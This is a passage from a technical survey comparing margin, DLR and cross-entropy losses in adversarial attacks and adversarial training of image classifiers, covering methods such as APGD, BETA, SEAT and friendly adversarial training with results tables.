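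Something similar may happen on real networks. Yamamura and colleagues found that when APGD maximised the margin loss on CIFAR-10, the runner-up changed at least once on only 1.36% of images, so the search nearly always kept targeting the class it started with. Their own attack changed the runner-up on 42.47% of images, and it ended with a different class in 96% of the cases where it succeeded after APGD had failed. A first stage using cross-entropy could help by changing the runner-up before the margin search begins. Recording the runner-up before and after each stage would test this.

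The other combinations that Antoniou and colleagues tried fit this account. Alternating between the margin loss and DLR gave almost no gain, as expected, since the two losses usually push the input toward the same class. The choice between them also made little difference after a cross-entropy stage. On the Hendrycks CIFAR-100 model, the margin loss alone left 30.84% accuracy and DLR alone left 32.34%, but after 50 steps of cross-entropy both left 29.43%. Adding DLR as a third stage changed the results very little.

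The three-stage attack was also stronger than each of AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks in its untargeted form, on all 15 CIFAR-10 models. It used a fixed step size and no momentum. Its lead over the best of the three ranged from 0.11 to 1.08 points.

Antoniou and colleagues suggest that changing the loss could also explain the success of Margin Decomposition, which follows one part of the margin before maximising the whole. With matching step sizes, their three-stage attack was stronger than Margin Decomposition on 13 of 15 models, by at most 0.47 points. But the 15 models exclude Adv-Interp, Sense and the Bilateral models, where Margin Decomposition made its largest gains, so imbalanced gradients may still matter on those models.

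### Order, separate runs and fixed mixtures

Cross-entropy works better as the first stage than as the second. On the 15 CIFAR-10 models, reversing the order left accuracy about 0.4 points higher on average, although the reversed attack still beat either loss alone. One likely reason is that the margin loss directly measures progress towards an error, whereas cross-entropy can rise without bringing an error closer.

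Antoniou and colleagues also tested whether the second stage has to continue from the first. They ran 50 steps on each loss separately, both from the original image, and counted an image as broken if either run succeeded. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.77 points more than the better 100-step attack did, while the two-stage attack lowered it by 1.05 points more. So about three-quarters of the benefit came from trying both losses, and the rest came from continuing from the first stage's endpoint.

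Adding the losses in fixed proportions was less effective. Antoniou and colleagues tried two mixtures, and even the better one was weaker than the two separate runs on every CIFAR-10 model. (The printed weights seem to be swapped, since the mixture labelled 75% cross-entropy gives results close to the margin loss's.) A fixed mixture compromises between the two losses at every step. The probability margin and MIFPE avoid this by shifting gradually towards the margin direction, like a two-stage attack without a sudden switch.

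### The 2026 change from cross-entropy to DLR

Al-Najjar and Jelasity change the loss much earlier. Their Variant A uses cross-entropy only in APGD's initialisation, which takes one gradient calculation on a deterministic model, and DLR for the rest of the run. That one gradient can have a large effect because APGD's first step of 2ε moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient to one end of its allowed range. Variant B uses DLR in the initialisation and cross-entropy for the rest. The last column gives results for targeted APGD, which targets several classes in separate runs.

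| Dataset, WRN-28-10 | Cross-entropy | DLR | Variant A | Variant B | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.28% | 68.23% | 67.67% | 69.55% | 67.29% |
| SVHN | 68.27% | 66.21% | 65.11% | 67.51% | 64.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.06% | 39.59% | 39.00% | 43.01% | 38.81% |
| TinyImageNet | 37.43% | 32.52% | 31.44% | 36.45% | 31.28% |

Variant A was stronger than DLR alone on all eight of these models, and on four others from RobustBench that Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked with five restarts. Variant B was always stronger than cross-entropy alone but weaker than DLR alone. In the older experiment, the reversed order had beaten both single losses. This difference makes sense because the margin loss controlled half of the run in that experiment, while DLR controls only the start in Variant B.

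The two variants may differ in more than the order of their losses. APGD stores the point with the highest loss so far and returns to it whenever it halves the step size. Cross-entropy is always positive, while DLR is never above zero on a correctly classified image. If Variant A keeps the cross-entropy value from the initialisation as its first record, no DLR value can exceed it until the classifier makes an error. The attack would then keep returning to a point near the start and searching again with shorter steps. Variant B would not do this, because its first cross-entropy value would replace the DLR record. Al-Najjar and Jelasity say that they left the rest of APGD unchanged, but do not explain how they compare values across the two losses. Resetting the record whenever the attack switches losses would show whether this matters.

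An extended version, Variant A+, adds a few steps before the main DLR search. In these steps, the attacker maximises the negative of the targeted DLR loss for the class with the tenth-highest logit. Because the target's logit is so far below the correct class's, the loss's denominator makes this lower the correct class's logit and raise the third- and fourth-highest ones. The steps therefore favour several wrong classes at once, as cross-entropy does. The attacker ends these steps when the class ranked tenth stops changing.

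Variant A+ came within 0.2 points of targeted APGD on seven of the eight models and within 0.7 on SVHN. On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, it took 275 seconds, compared with 1,938 for the targeted attack. When Al-Najjar and Jelasity combined each untargeted attack with the targeted one, the choice of untargeted loss hardly mattered. All five combinations left between 67.25% and 67.31% accuracy on the same CIFAR-10 network. The large differences between losses therefore matter mainly to attackers who do not have time to try several target classes.

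### What the two-stage results say about convergence

When a second loss breaks an image that the margin loss could not, the margin search stopped below the highest value of M, because it missed an adversarial example that existed. On 5,000 images, the two-stage attack reduced the Engstrom ImageNet model's accuracy by 2.64 points more than the margin loss alone, so the margin search stopped below the maximum on at least 132 of them. It may have converged to a local maximum on those images, or it may still have been moving.

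The same reasoning fails for cross-entropy, because its highest value can be at a correctly classified point. Researchers cannot tell from robust accuracy alone whether a search reached such a point or got stuck at a lower value. They would have to compare the cross-entropy where the first search ended with its value at the adversarial example found later. A higher value at the adversarial example would prove that the first search had missed the maximum, but a lower one would leave both explanations open.

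Antoniou and colleagues also measured how far the image moved at each step, averaged over 100 images on each of three models. The steps eventually became short with a single loss, then suddenly lengthened when the loss changed. They interpret this as a wider search. But changing the loss is bound to cause some movement, because the gradients of the two losses generally differ at some pixels. One could test whether the new loss itself helps by comparing it with a second stage that keeps the old loss but starts with a random disturbance of similar size.

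Together, the separate 50-step runs with each loss broke more images than 100 steps with either loss alone, so the second half of a single-loss run broke fewer additional images than a fresh run with the other loss. This is evidence of diminishing returns, which can begin well before a search reaches the best point.

Stable results across restarts don't prove that an attack has converged. With a step size that shrinks towards zero, using five starts instead of one lowered accuracy under the three-stage attack by less than 0.2 points on each of the 15 CIFAR-10 models. Croce and Hein had tested five of these models with AutoAttack, which still gave accuracies 0.1 to 0.4 points lower.

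## Margin losses inside adversarial training

In the inner step of adversarial training, PGD perturbs the training images to raise a loss, and in the outer step, the developer updates the weights to lower it. The loss is usually cross-entropy in both steps. The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) describes cross-entropy as a frequent choice for the inner step, and *Robust Alignment* (2026) still uses the common attack of ten PGD steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. The attack in TRADES instead maximises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities have moved from those on the unperturbed image.

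A developer can use the margin loss M in the inner step and cross-entropy in the outer step. Training does not differentiate through the attack, so M affects the weights only by changing the image used in the outer step. In the earlier example, where the runner-up class cannot overtake the true one, a margin attack on the cat picture ends with logits of 2 for cat, 1.5 for dog and −5 for truck. The cross-entropy is 0.475, and the outer step mainly lowers the dog logit. An attack that moved toward truck instead would end with logits of 2, 0.5 and 3. The picture would then be misclassified, with a cross-entropy of 1.372, and the outer step would mainly lower the truck logit.

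The margin M would be a poor outer loss. On a correctly classified image, doubling every logit doubles the true class's lead, so training could lower M indefinitely without changing any prediction.

### Why the attacker and the defender may need different losses

Robey and colleagues start from a game in which the attacker maximises the classification error and the defender minimises it. Each player needs a surrogate loss, and Robey and colleagues argue that the two should differ.

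The defender needs an upper bound on the error, because minimizing the bound also limits the error. Cross-entropy divided by log 2 is such a bound, since every misclassified point has a cross-entropy of at least log 2. The attacker needs a function whose maximum is at a misclassified point whenever one exists. M always meets this requirement, but cross-entropy can fail to, as in the linear three-class example. Robey and colleagues therefore have the attacker maximize M and the defender minimize cross-entropy, which makes the game non-zero-sum.

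They also claim that training on cross-entropy perturbations does not guarantee any improvement in robustness. This is too strong, because the standard objective is still an upper bound on the worst-case error. If an attack found the highest cross-entropy in the allowed region and training pushed it below log 2, the network would classify every point in the region correctly. Training on the point with the largest M gives a tighter bound, because the cross-entropy at that point cannot exceed the highest cross-entropy in the region. Both guarantees assume a perfect search, which PGD does not provide.

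### The BETA algorithm and its cost

Robey and colleagues call their attack BETA, for "best targeted attack". Like MultiTargeted, it makes a separate run for each wrong class. BETA adversarial training treats each image as follows:

1. Make one copy of the image for each of the K − 1 wrong classes and give each copy its own perturbation.
2. For a fixed number of steps, raise z_j − z_y on the copy for class j, projecting after each step.
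3. Keep the copy with the largest final margin.
4. Compute the cross-entropy on that copy and update the weights.

With ten classes and ten steps, the attack takes 90 gradient steps per image, compared with 10 for ordinary PGD. If the weight update counts as one more step, training takes about eight times as much computation. The amount of computation grows with the number of classes.

Step 3 keeps only one of the copies. A smoothed version keeps them all and weights each copy's cross-entropy in proportion to exp(μM_j), where M_j is the margin copy j reached and μ is a constant. With μ = 1 and final margins of 1 for dog and 0 for truck, the dog copy gets a weight of 0.73 and the truck copy 0.27. A large μ puts nearly all the weight on the copy with the largest margin, which approximates the original rule.

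BETA can also be used to test robustness. On nine highly ranked CIFAR-10 networks, 30 steps with the RMSprop optimiser gave accuracies 0.03 to 0.17 points above AutoAttack's, in about a fifth of the time. Targeted APGD with 30 steps was as strong or slightly stronger on all nine, so these results support attacking every class more than BETA's loss or optimiser.

### Robust overfitting

During adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images often peaks soon after the developer first lowers the learning rate, then falls as training continues. This decline is called robust overfitting. Developers usually limit it by early stopping, which means keeping the checkpoint that has the highest accuracy under attack on a separate validation set.

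Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested the best and the final checkpoint of each with five attacks. The table gives the lowest accuracy across the five attacks.

| Training method | Attack steps per image | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on cross-entropy | 10 | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
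| TRADES | 10 | 81.64% | 43.34% | 40.97% |
| MART | 10 | 78.80% | 44.81% | 41.12% |
| BETA, 5 steps per class | 45 | 87.02% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| BETA, 10 steps per class | 90 | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps per class | 180 | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

PGD training lost 4.2 points between its best and final checkpoints, while the three BETA versions lost at most 0.4. BETA's benefit is much smaller with early stopping. BETA with ten steps per class was then only 0.7 points ahead of PGD training, and BETA with five steps was 2.2 points behind despite using more than four times as many attack steps.

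The size of the fall also depends on the attack used to measure it. The PGD-trained network lost 6.8 points under ten-step PGD but only 1.7 under APGD. Its final checkpoint had 42.62% accuracy under APGD and 39.45% under plain 40-step PGD, which is surprising because APGD is normally the stronger attack.

Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting comes from using an improper surrogate loss. Their experiment does not isolate the effect of the loss, because BETA also makes nine runs per image and uses far more computation. It would be fairer to compare BETA with training that uses nine ten-step cross-entropy runs and keeps the most damaging result, or to compare standard training with training that uses a single ten-step run on M. The claim could also be tested on two-class problems, where both losses lead PGD to the same perturbations. Robust overfitting should disappear there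 if the choice of surrogate causes it.

A badly chosen inner loss could explain why a network never becomes very robust, but it does not explain why robustness on test images falls late in training.

### Single-step training

The form of adversarial training that needs the least compute takes one sign step per image, an attack known as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). During this training, accuracy under PGD can drop to zero within one epoch while accuracy under FGSM stays high, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. In the experiments of Robey and colleagues, the final FGSM-trained network kept 94.22% accuracy under FGSM and 0.00% under APGD. Its accuracy on unperturbed images was only 75.43%, so the FGSM perturbations raised its accuracy.

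Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, connect this failure to curvature. One step works well only if the loss is nearly linear around the image, and they found that the linear approximation became much worse at the moment of collapse. Their method, SEAT, adds a penalty for this error:

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ · ∇ℓ(x)|

where ℓ is the loss and δ the perturbation. The attacker starts from a random point and takes one sign step that increases M plus the penalty. The weights then minimise cross-entropy plus the penalty. The full version also uses "flooding", which stops the training loss from falling below a chosen level.

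Li and Yu removed one component at a time. The figures are CIFAR-10 accuracies.

| Version | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| full method | 57.23% | 54.08% | 45.8% |
| without the proposed attack | 54.78% | 50.20% | 44.3% |
| without the linearity penalty | 52.58% | 46.06% | 42.2% |
| without flooding | 55.38% | 50.66% | 44.3% |

The proposed attack raised accuracy by 3.9 points under PGD but by only 1.5 under AutoAttack. The smaller figure is the more reliable measure of its benefit. Even that gain may not come entirely from the margin loss, because the attack also maximises the linearity penalty. Removing the penalty lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.6 points, more than removing the attack did.

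A margin loss may matter more in a one-step attack, which depends entirely on its first gradient. A longer cross-entropy attack can correct its direction as the logits change. Li and Yu report that the margin loss helped more in single-step training than in multi-step training, but their evidence is plots of the loss around randomly chosen images. The loss surface looked flatter with the margin loss, especially for the single-step methods. They do not report robust accuracies for the two losses at different numbers of steps.

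SEAT's main attraction is its short training time. With flooding, it trained in about 45 minutes, compared with 22 hours for TRADES, and had 45.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 46.4% for TRADES. Under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, SEAT appeared to be more accurate than TRADES, at 50.9% to 49.0%.

### When a margin loss makes training worse

For *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained more than 150 robust networks to compare design choices, including the inner loss. Using the margin loss as the inner loss led to gradient masking, which was worst when the outer loss was plain cross-entropy and milder with TRADES.

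The standard training attack took ten steps of 2/255. The final test combined APGD on cross-entropy, APGD on DLR and a MultiTargeted attack with ten restarts of 200 steps. This combination can expose masking that a short PGD attack would miss.

This result seems to conflict with BETA's, but the two attacks may affect training differently. A single run on M targets only the current runner-up. A network could resist it by keeping several wrong classes close together, so that the attack keeps switching targets or picks a class that cannot overtake the true one. BETA targets every wrong class, which makes this kind of defence harder. Training one network with a single ten-step run on M and another with BETA, then testing both with AutoAttack, would check this explanation.

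A margin term in the outer loss carries a similar risk. MART adds −log(1 − p_r) to the usual cross-entropy, where p_r is the probability of the most likely wrong class, so training also lowers that probability. One large MART network trained by Gowal, Qin and colleagues had 71.08% accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 60.63% under their stronger attacks. MART also gives extra weight to images that the network misclassifies before any attack, so the margin term may not be the cause of the gap.

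### Larger training budgets and the gap between PGD and PGD-CW

Zhang and colleagues studied training with a larger budget than the one used in testing. Their method, friendly adversarial training, stops PGD shortly after the first misclassification instead of continuing to raise the cross-entropy. A parameter τ sets how many more steps the attack takes after that misclassification. They argue that ordinary PGD at a large budget pushes images so far into other classes that the network can no longer fit them.

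Stopping at once, with τ = 0, resembles clipping the margin loss at κ = 0. Clipping hardly affects measured robust accuracy, but it can affect training because the weights depend on where the attack ends. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy on unperturbed images fell as τ increased, while robust accuracy rose until τ was about 2 and then levelled off.

On CIFAR-10, they trained networks with budgets from 0.03 to 0.15 and tested them at 8/255, or about 0.031. As the training budget grew, accuracy rose under cross-entropy PGD but fell under PGD-CW, with a clear weakness at budgets above about 0.075. The pattern applies mainly to friendly adversarial training, since standard adversarial training lost accuracy under both attacks once its budget passed about 0.06. The printed formula for their PGD-CW subtracts κ outside any hinge, so the margin has no cap.

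Their results for larger networks show the start of the divergence. The test budget is again about 8/255:

| Method | Training budget | PGD-20 | PGD-CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| friendly training | 8/255 | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| friendly training | 16/255 | 49.86% | 48.65% |
| friendly training with TRADES | 8/255 | 56.65% | 54.51% |
| friendly training with TRADES | 16/255 | 57.67% | 54.62% |
| friendly training with MART | 8/255 | 57.89% | 52.28% |
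| friendly training with MART | 16/255 | 59.13% | 52.85% |

Doubling the training budget raised accuracy under both PGD and PGD-CW, but the gain was about twice as large or more under PGD. With TRADES, accuracy rose by 1.0 point under PGD and 0.1 under PGD-CW. A budget of 16/255 is about 0.063, which is below the range where accuracy under PGD-CW clearly falls.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the divergence to the different gradients of the two losses. The attacks search in different directions and produce different kinds of images, so a network trained on one kind may not resist the other. This explains why accuracy under PGD-CW might stop rising, but not fully why it falls. Accuracy on unperturbed images also declines at larger training budgets, which may account for part of the fall. Training at a large budget may also bring the wrong classes' logits closer together. Cross-entropy PGD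 would then spread its gradient over more classes and become a weaker test.

*MMA Training* (2018) gives a theoretical reason why larger budgets can stop helping. Cross-entropy training approximately raises a lower bound on the distance from an image to the nearest misclassified point. This holds as long as the budget does not exceed the smallest distance at which the true class's probability can fall to one half. With a much larger budget, training raises an upper bound instead, so the distance itself may not grow.

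Whatever the cause, true robust accuracy cannot exceed the lower of the two figures. For the MART network trained at 16/255, PGD-20 must have missed adversarial examples on at least 6.3% of the test images.

Training and testing on the same loss can reverse a ranking. In the BETA experiments, the PGD-trained network's best checkpoint beat the BETA-trained network's under ten-step PGD, 46.74% to 45.67%, but lost to it under ten-step BETA, 43.64% to 44.54%. The two were almost equal under APGD, at 44.36% for the PGD-trained network and 44.32% for the BETA-trained one.
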